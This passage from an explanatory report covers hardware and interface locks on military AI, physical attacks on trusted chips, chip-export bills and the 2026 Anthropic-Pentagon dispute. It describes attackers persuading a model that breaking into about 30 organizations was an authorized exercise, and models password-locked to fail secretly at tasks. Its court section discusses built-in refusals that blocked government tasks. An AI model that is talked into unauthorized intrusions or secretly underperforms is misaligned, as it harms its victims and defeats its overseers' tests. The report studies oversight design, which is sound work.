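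### Four places for a lock

| Place | What the unit can still do without permission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Nothing that needs the model | Routine work needs the key too, so the model will usually be unlocked |
| A separate module | Everything except the restricted task | The general model may manage part of that task anyway |
| The chip | Whatever fits within its allowance of computing | The chip can't easily tell a harmful calculation from a harmless one |
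| The weapon interface | Analyze, plan and recommend | People can still act on the recommendations |

If a unit uses the locked model every day for translation and supplies, it will ask for permission every day, and the authority will probably start approving requests without reading them. If the lock covers only a module that the unit needs twice a year, each request is unusual enough to get attention.

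*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three parts of a lock on the chip. A license is a digital file that the chip reads, a meter measures a quantity such as clock cycles or energy, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

Some existing AI chips could get a basic form of offline licensing through new firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that this could take less than a year for chips that verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure memory. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, had all three features. The chip would check its license offline, so it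 would not need a constant connection to the licensing authority. Petrie acknowledged that without hardware changes, the system would remain open to physical attack.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal to close that gap. It proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see everything going in and out and enforce rules on it. Tampering would wipe the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently ruining it, much as a late-model PAL ruins a warhead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting existing hardware, which would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips.

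A meter on the chip limits how much computing it can do, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. The retraining that revived knowledge of biological threats in the *Deep Ignorance* models took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. An allowance that let a single chip run all week for ordinary work would permit nearly five times that much. Gomes also points out that people can now run smaller models on consumer hardware, where a lock on data-center chips has no effect.

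### Why the weapon interface is closest to a PAL

An interface lock sits between an AI system and a launcher, a warhead's fuze or a network connection, and passes on a command only if a valid permission is present. Locks on nuclear weapons work in much the same way. A crew can study the target, plan the mission and load the weapon, but cannot arm it while it is locked.

The lock works the same way however the model reached its decision, even if someone has retrained the model, an enemy has deceived it, or headquarters has just replaced it. This is a large advantage for a military that wants new models in service within 30 days of release, because engineers can test the lock thoroughly once and keep it when the model changes.

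Burak Oktenli argues for such a lock in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He starts from a cyberattack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers convinced a model that breaking into about 30 organizations was an authorized defensive exercise. Oktenli wants the binding check to sit outside the model, where persuasion can't affect it, and preferably in hardware that the AI system doesn't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrived.

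He would also require stricter permission for higher-stakes actions. A system could freely gather sensor data or reposition itself, but a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it attacks) would need a person's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. This makes the lock depend partly on the AI model again, because if the model that proposes the strike also identifies the building, mistaking a clinic for a depot would lower the level of approval required. A separate map and navigation receiver could set the level instead, although maps go out of date and enemies jam navigation signals. Requiring approval for every strike avoids the problem but takes more of people's time.

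Oktenli also warns that a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm, which a lock that checks one command at a time would miss. The permission can limit the total instead. For example, it can allow only two strikes within a five-kilometer circle during the next hour, however the model arranges its steps.

He reports no tests of his design, but the fire-inhibit switch on Aegis ships is a simple version of it. The switch's key stays on board, so a frightened crew could unlock it more easily than a PAL.

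An interface lock is much less useful for software that only gives advice. Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, was not connected to a launcher. A lock could have blocked any strike order that lacked proof that someone had examined the file for ten minutes, but it could not have ensured that the reviewer spent that time thinking about it.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on trusted execution environments, the protected areas in modern processors that are supposed to keep software and data private even on somebody else's computer. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack worked on Intel's and AMD's latest protections, whereas two other recent attacks had worked only on servers with an older kind of memory.

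SC Media reports that the researchers obtained the secret keys that sign attestations and could use them to undermine Nvidia's protections for AI work. In the cyberattack example, someone with such a key could make a compromised server look approved. The authority would then send that server the decryption key, and every later step would work as designed but provide no protection.

Intel (2025) responded to the research by saying that such physical attacks remain out of scope, meaning that it doesn't promise its products will stop them. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. This policy is reasonable for a cloud company, whose servers sit in a guarded building. But a technician at a forward base, or an enemy who has captured the base, has the physical access that the vendors don't protect against and that the designers of the best PALs planned for.

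The attack is strong evidence against using an ordinary commercial server as a military lock. It is weaker evidence against a sealed enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it, because an attacker would have to get through the enclosure first. Nobody has published a test showing that such an enclosure would survive months in a well-equipped laboratory. The authority can also remove a missing server from its list and refuse its requests, if it learns of the loss in time.

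### Erasing the key

Armed forces have long designed equipment with capture in mind. Military encryption devices have a control that wipes ("zeroizes") their keys, and some wipe them automatically when someone opens the case. US weapon programs also use anti-tamper measures to slow an enemy who takes captured equipment apart. The Pentagon classifies most of the details, so outsiders can't judge how well these measures work.

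A military unit that is about to be overrun has time to wipe a model's encryption key. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. Overwriting it at two gigabytes per second would take 100 seconds, and the unit would have to do this for every copy. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a device can erase it almost instantly and leave every encrypted copy unreadable. The device must also cut power to the memory that holds the decrypted weights so that they fade.

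People may not manage even simple steps in time. In 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane had to land in China after a collision, and its crew failed to destroy all the secret material on board before Chinese forces took the aircraft. Automatic erasure avoids this problem, but a hard landing or a faulty sensor can trigger it. For an AI model, such a false alarm does fairly little harm, because the encrypted file survives and headquarters can resend the key if the link still works.

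### Chip-security bills in 2026

Congress is closer to requiring trackers on AI chips than to requiring locks. Its main concern is smuggling to China. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. The Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced AI chips to have location verification before companies export them. The department would also have a year to study stronger measures, including protection against tampering, checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. It could then take up to two more years to require the measures it found appropriate, so exported chips might not have anything like a PAL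 until three years after the bill became law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip security bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A milder amendment, proposed in June for the House defense bill, began with an assessment and incentives for industry (House Rules Committee, 2026).

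On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the measures needed from congressional negotiators, but they had not become law by December 4. The Chip Security Act would now have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

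According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Representative Bill Foster once planned to go further, with rules that would stop a chip from starting up without a proper license, which would be a true lock. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even the milder tracking rules "potentially infeasible", while Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 it announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

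Nvidia's location-verification software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not from the nearest Malaysian city across the strait.

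Critics fear that any built-in control will give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone included it. The comparison fits a remote shutdown feature better than a location check, since an enemy who hijacked a shutdown feature could disable thousands of chips at once, perhaps during a war.

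None of these rules would put a lock on the American military's chips at home. But if export rules lead manufacturers to build secure licensing into every chip, armed forces could buy the hardware far more cheaply than they could develop it.

### What a warhead has that a model lacks

A warhead's lock stays with it, but software can be copied without its lock, so the best substitute is to decrypt a model's weights only inside secure hardware. Every machine that can run the model could still leak the weights, and after one leak, anyone who obtained them could run the model without the lock. If an army runs a model on 500 servers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the decrypted weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent.

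Serving the model remotely from two guarded buildings would reduce that to 0.2 percent at the same rate per site, and probably further, because the guards would keep most attackers away from the hardware. But the units would then depend on a working link, and the enemy would have two valuable buildings to bomb. Remote serving also doesn't fully prevent copying, since a user can train another model to imitate its answers.

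A soldier who has read a PAL code can write it down, but in the five-step unlock the key travels encrypted to the chip, so nobody in the unit sees it. This leaves the unit without a manual backup. If the chip fails, an officer at headquarters can't read out the code over the phone. Anything the module has already produced also remains usable after the unlock expires, so an attack program it wrote in the first hour will still work on the second day.

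Updates are a bigger problem for AI than for warheads, which engineers seldom redesign. With one new model a month and one software patch a week, somebody has to approve 64 changes a year, and anyone who can approve a change can approve a version without the lock. Requiring signatures from two separate organizations slows repairs, but it makes an unlocked version harder to approve, as long as the chip also blocks older versions with known flaws from being reinstalled.

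The hardest difference to deal with is that a general model has no clear line between permitted and restricted uses, whereas a PAL designer knows exactly which event to prevent. An army can lock its targeting module, but an analyst could still ask the unlocked general model to sort a spreadsheet of phone records by how closely each person's calls resemble a known fighter's. The most practical answer is to lock what surrounds the model, such as the intelligence database, the connection to the weapon and the tools for entering other networks. These locks don't control advice that the model can work out from material the unit already has.

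### Lost links, expired permissions and jamming

A permission that expires soon limits what an enemy can do with a captured system, but it also makes lockouts more likely. Suppose a unit renews its permission constantly while its link works, so that it has a fresh one when an outage begins. If outages last six hours on average and their lengths are exponentially distributed, the share that outlasts a permission of *T* hours is e^(−*T*/6).

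| Permission lasts | Outages that cause a lockout | Longest use by a captor who can't renew it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 37% | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 1.8% | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 0.0006% | 72 hours |

A one-day permission looks like a good compromise in these illustrative figures, but they cover only accidental outages. An enemy who knows that permissions last 24 hours will try to jam the link for longer. The unit could instead count uses, so that a permission allows, say, 20 missions. Jamming then can't make the permission expire, but someone who captured the unit could use any missions left.

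Counting the number of uses also removes the need for an accurate clock. Many devices set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam or imitate. A device with the wrong time could reject a valid permission or accept an expired one.

Some links that survive jamming are too slow for modern cryptography. Extremely low frequency radio, for example, carries one bit per minute. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long and would take about eight and a half hours to send at that rate, while a 12-digit code would take 40 minutes. The authority could store the full permission in the secure chip beforehand and later send only a short code to activate it. Short codes are easy to guess, so the chip would also have to limit the number of tries.

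The unit can also lock itself out by mistake. If a technician installs an urgent patch before the authority has added it to the approved list, the fingerprint changes and the authority's computer refuses the request. Headquarters should therefore approve patches before distributing them and let the unit return to the last approved version, unless that version has a serious flaw.

Someone also has to decide in advance what the system does when a permission expires. Oktenli proposes that it abort. That suits a loitering munition, which can fly to a safe area or crash somewhere empty. An expired permission should block new attacks but leave navigation on, or the lock could bring a drone down on a town. In missile defense, holding fire may lead to more deaths than firing. The 2003 restriction on Patriot carried the same risk. If jamming is expected, a defensive battery needs its permission before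 the attack starts, so someone has to issue it on a warning that may be false.

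## Who should hold the key to a military AI system

A lock can't restrain the person who holds its key, so each possible holder leaves a different group unrestrained. If a brigade commander issues the permissions for an AI system, for example, the lock stops the brigade's units from misusing the system, but not the commander.

| Holder | Misuse it can stop | Can it answer in time? | Why the user might refuse it |
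|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Uses the company thinks unsafe or wrong, even if the government orders them | Only with cleared staff on call day and night | A private company could veto an operation |
| A higher commander | Improvised use by a frightened or rogue unit | Usually, while the link works | The enemy may cut the link |
| A civilian official | Misuse by the armed forces | Sometimes, for a few requests | One busy person becomes a bottleneck |
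| A separate agency | Misuse by the forces and their civilian leaders, if it is independent | Rarely within minutes | It doesn't answer for a lost battle |
| Several jointly | Whatever a required holder refuses | As fast as the slowest required holder | There are more ways to be locked out |

The company that makes a military AI model knows the most about how it fails, but has the weakest claim to decide how a country fights. In 2026 the Pentagon and an AI company went to court over how much influence such a company may keep.

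### The limits Anthropic wanted

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

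That fall, while the two sides were discussing a wider rollout, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

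The company that makes an AI system is well placed to judge the argument about weapons, which is mostly technical. The argument about surveillance is mostly political, so the company has no special authority to settle it, even if its view is right.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic was formally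 designated a supply chain risk on March 3.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, attacked the Pentagon through the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. On March 4, two days after signing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

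### A phone call during an attack

Michael later explained in a court declaration what he meant by a role in approving operations. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

In February 2026, The Washington Post reported a more dramatic version from a defense official, who said Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. Michael's account of the December meeting, as Lin describes it, doesn't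 mention a missile. The two accounts may concern different conversations, and the public record doesn't settle what Amodei said.

Requiring officers to call the AI company during a missile attack would be a poor safeguard, whoever proposed it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and officers need part of that time to confirm the warning. The company's duty manager would also have to judge the attack with less information than the officer calling. If the company and the military agree that missile defense is acceptable, they can write that into the contract so that no call is needed.

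### What the company could do to a deployed model

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector said under oath that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't see the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down. It can't patch a model like ordinary software, so any change means training a new one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it.

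The witnesses worked for Anthropic, but the government had a strong reason to contradict them and offered no evidence that they were wrong. Instead, it changed its argument. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

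Anthropic didn't hold a key, because its two limits were terms in a contract that it couldn't technically enforce or directly monitor. OpenAI says it kept more technical control through its cloud-only contract.

The remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to fail at tasks it disapproved of. Password-locked models show that this is technically possible, and a buyer's tests could miss a behavior with an unusual trigger. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only difference it still claimed was that it didn't trust Anthropic. A company with moral objections has a motive that others may lack, but a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections and offer to leave.

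### Two courts and two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The law behind the designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also pointed out that the government's conduct didn't fit its stated fear, since Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model and officials later discussed working with the company on a newer one, Mythos. Lin canceled the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

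The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which Congress passed in 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under that law, and on September 25 it upheld this one by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that can stop it from doing what government users ask.

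| | California court, August | Appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Claude's earlier refusals | A health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | Built-in limits had stopped government tasks more than once |
| The question about a military operation | One executive asked a supplier about it; Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection | A dispute that left the Pentagon unsure Claude would perform |
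| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld |

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws. The government told the appeals court that the designations were separate actions and that the California ruling on one did not undo the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

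The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks collapsed. Lin noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. That statement was also the company's refusal, so timing alone can't show whether refusing or speaking publicly provoked Hegseth. Hegseth's post attacked both the company's "rhetoric" and its terms. The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented without reaching this issue because she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the designation.

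A defense secretary could apply the appeals ruling's reasoning to other AI makers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

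The best argument on the other side is about uncertainty and doesn't require any suspicion of sabotage. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the maker of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. Officers who don't know whether a model will refuse have to plan as if it might. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different model but a weaker reason to exclude the company from other work. Anthropic's lawyer made much the same point to the appeals judges, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

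Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the September ruling stood.

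### Suppliers that did have a switch

The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's veto had a precedent. In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and lost their connection near the coast.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had not been on, that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed it was, and that Musk had refused their urgent request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had ordered an actual shutdown elsewhere in Ukraine that same fall, during a counteroffensive, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

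Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting it off, though both would have looked the same to the drones' operators. Musk may have been right about the danger of escalation, but he made a decision about war and peace that no government had assigned to him, and the Ukrainians discovered the limit only when they reached it. In 2023 the Pentagon itself began buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave a government more say over the terms.

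A maker's lock can also be too weak. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the small-drone market, used to program its drones not to fly in certain areas, such as around airports. In less sensitive areas, a pilot with a verified account could remove the restriction in the app. In the most sensitive areas, the pilot had to send DJI proof of permission and wait for the company to unlock a particular drone for a set place and time.

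This was external authorization on a large scale, and DJI chose to end it in the United States in January 2025, when it replaced the blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI argued that American regulators had never required the blocks, that operators were responsible for flying legally, and that waiting for an unlock had delayed legitimate work, including rescues. The announcement came days after a small drone had damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Brendan Schulman, who once led DJI's policy work, warned that the change could greatly affect safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace rules.

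Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes kill switches altogether. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent shutdown control is a single weakness that hackers and hostile states would eventually find, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepted features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

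Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about suspected backdoors in its chips. The argument is still sound against a switch that someone other than the owner controls, which is what Pakistan feared in American-made locks. It is weaker against a lock whose keys belong to the armed force that owns the chip. Such a lock could still have flaws, but a foreign company or government couldn't use it against the owner at will.

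### Outside the unit, inside the force

Commanders have good reasons to think that outside control makes a force unreliable. Permission may not arrive, the enemy may bomb or bribe the key holder, and the key holder may have other interests, as Musk did. Units that expect a refusal will also look for a workaround or a less restricted model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers lost communications the strongest case for letting a weapon act without human control, because a drone that must wait for permission is useless once the enemy jams its link. The group adds that a mistake is also most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back.

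People usually reply by pointing to permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. The crew must get the code from higher up its own chain of command, so it depends on people who want to win the same war and will answer for losing it. The enemy can still cut communications between them, but no third party can refuse to help, which is a good answer to the objection to companies holding the key.

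A higher commander is therefore the natural holder for most urgent uses. The commander can usually answer quickly and isn't under fire. But the commander may believe the same false alarm, and sometimes wants the looser setting more than the unit does. In Israel's 2023 campaign, the orders that raised the limits on civilian deaths came from above, so giving the high command the key would not have prevented the change. Giving the key to someone close to the fighting also weakens the safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but would let operational commanders waive it.

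A civilian official who holds the key, such as the defense secretary, can stop the armed forces from widening a war on their own. But if units asked for 200 unlocks a day and the official spent five minutes on each, the work would take nearly 17 hours. The official would soon hand the work to staff, who would then hold the key. This arrangement suits capabilities that a country expects to use a few times a year.

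After the Second World War, the United States kept its nuclear weapons in the custody of a separate civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and President Truman refused in 1948 to transfer them to the armed forces. The military argued that it could not count on weapons that another organization had to hand over in an emergency. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred a small number of bomb cores to the Air Force, and by the late 1960s the military had custody of nearly the whole stockpile. The agency's control first weakened during a crisis, as critics of outside control would expect. Coded locks later restored some separation between holding the weapons and being able to use them, without requiring a physical handover.

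### Misuse ordered from the top

Permissive action links never protected against a launch ordered by the president. No other official has to agree to the order, and the unlock codes go out with it. The reply about the chain of command therefore works only when the danger comes from someone below the president.

Anthropic's two limits were aimed mainly at decisions made by senior officials. Such officials would probably have approved any program of mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon's leadership would decide whether to field an autonomous weapon. A key held by those officials would not have prevented either.

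Adding holders helps only if at least one is outside the chain of command and the lock can't open without that holder. Suppose, for illustration, that within ten minutes headquarters can reach a commander 90 percent of the time, a civilian official 80 percent and an independent agency 50 percent, with each chance independent of the others. If any two can open the lock, the system is available 85 percent of the time, but the commander and the official can leave the agency out. If the agency and at least one of the others must agree, availability falls to 49 percent. With a day's notice, when each of the three might be reachable 99 percent of the time, the system would be available about 99 percent of the time under the stricter rule.

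An outside body can hold the key when the decision can wait, and surveillance decisions usually can. American law already works this way for wiretaps in national security cases. A special court must approve them, but in an emergency the attorney general can authorize one at once and must apply to the court within seven days. A similar body could hold the key to the databases that a surveillance model needs. A battery facing incoming missiles could not use this arrangement, and a court reviewing a wrong launch a week later could not undo the harm.

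A maker can still refuse to sell. An open refusal during negotiations doesn't lock anyone out in the middle of a battle, as a switch could, because the buyer knows about it and has time to go elsewhere. But a refusal has little effect if a competitor agrees to the same request, as OpenAI and Google did.

An independent agency could do more, but only if it stays independent after its first serious disagreement with the president. If the president can dismiss its director, the replacement can release the key the same day.

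## Planned crisis modes for military AI

An outside body that is too slow to answer during an attack can approve a small set of operating modes for an AI system beforehand and have each one tested, so that nobody has to choose individual settings while an attack is under way.

A system with ten settings, each with four possible values, has more than a million configurations (4^10 = 1,048,576), and testers will have tried almost none of them. If operators are limited to four planned modes, there are only four configurations and twelve possible switches between them, which testers can try under many conditions. In 2003, Patriot crews combined automatic mode with launchers on standby, a configuration that commanders had improvised during the campaign.

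Planned modes also have a legal advantage over settings improvised in a crisis, because lawyers can review them beforehand. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, soldiers invalidate a weapon's legal review if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University prefer continuous control to set modes. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked the targets. This criticism applies to any mode that restricts only the final shot, so a good mode should also restrict the earlier steps. Annett and Giordano would write the commander's priorities into the software as weights that shift with conditions. But testers can't try every weighting,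 and a commander would struggle to know what the system permits at a given moment. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, which are closer to modes. The two want more human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A mass missile attack combines high risk with little time, so planners have to decide beforehand which matters more.

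A separate component, much simpler than the AI, enforces the modes. It checks each command against the current mode and blocks whatever the mode doesn't allow. The AI can request a stricter mode, but switching to a looser one requires signed permission from outside.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Aircraft engineers call a similar arrangement run-time assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, and a simple monitor watches it. If the controller is about to break a safety limit, the monitor overrides it with a thoroughly checked backup maneuver. The controller can be a person or an AI model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the controller. A lock on the weapon interface has the same advantage.

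The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can't avoid doing so. A drone flying toward a boundary at speed *v*, with braking *a*, needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 50 meters per second, with braking of 5 meters per second squared, the monitor must take over at least 250 meters from the boundary. At twice the speed it needs 1,000 meters.

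The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 13, which is probably more recent.

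The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so the designers wanted it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would scrape the ground. Pilots can also choose thinner margins for low flying or turn the system off, and that option made them trust it more. A monitor on a weapon needs to have just as few false alarms, but its crew should not be able to turn it off, because that would mostly risk other people's lives, whereas a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mostly risks their own.

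The Air Force used the same principle to let AI fly a fighter. The X-62A, a modified F-16, monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. In 2023 AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That doesn't include automatic trips, so it doesn't show how often the AI ran into a limit.

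Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their software doesn't switch abruptly to the backup but blends it with the pilot's command:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

*λ* is close to 0 far from a limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the limit. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but in 14 tests over five flights, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It briefly exceeded its g-force limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls were more complicated than the model of them. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

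Having a pilot try to defeat the monitor is a demanding test, though an AI might find commands that no pilot would think of. A launcher either fires or doesn't, so blending would not work and a weapon's monitor has to switch.

AI pilots have since taken on tasks closer to combat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight X-62A flights, using an operational sensor. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that AI was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision.

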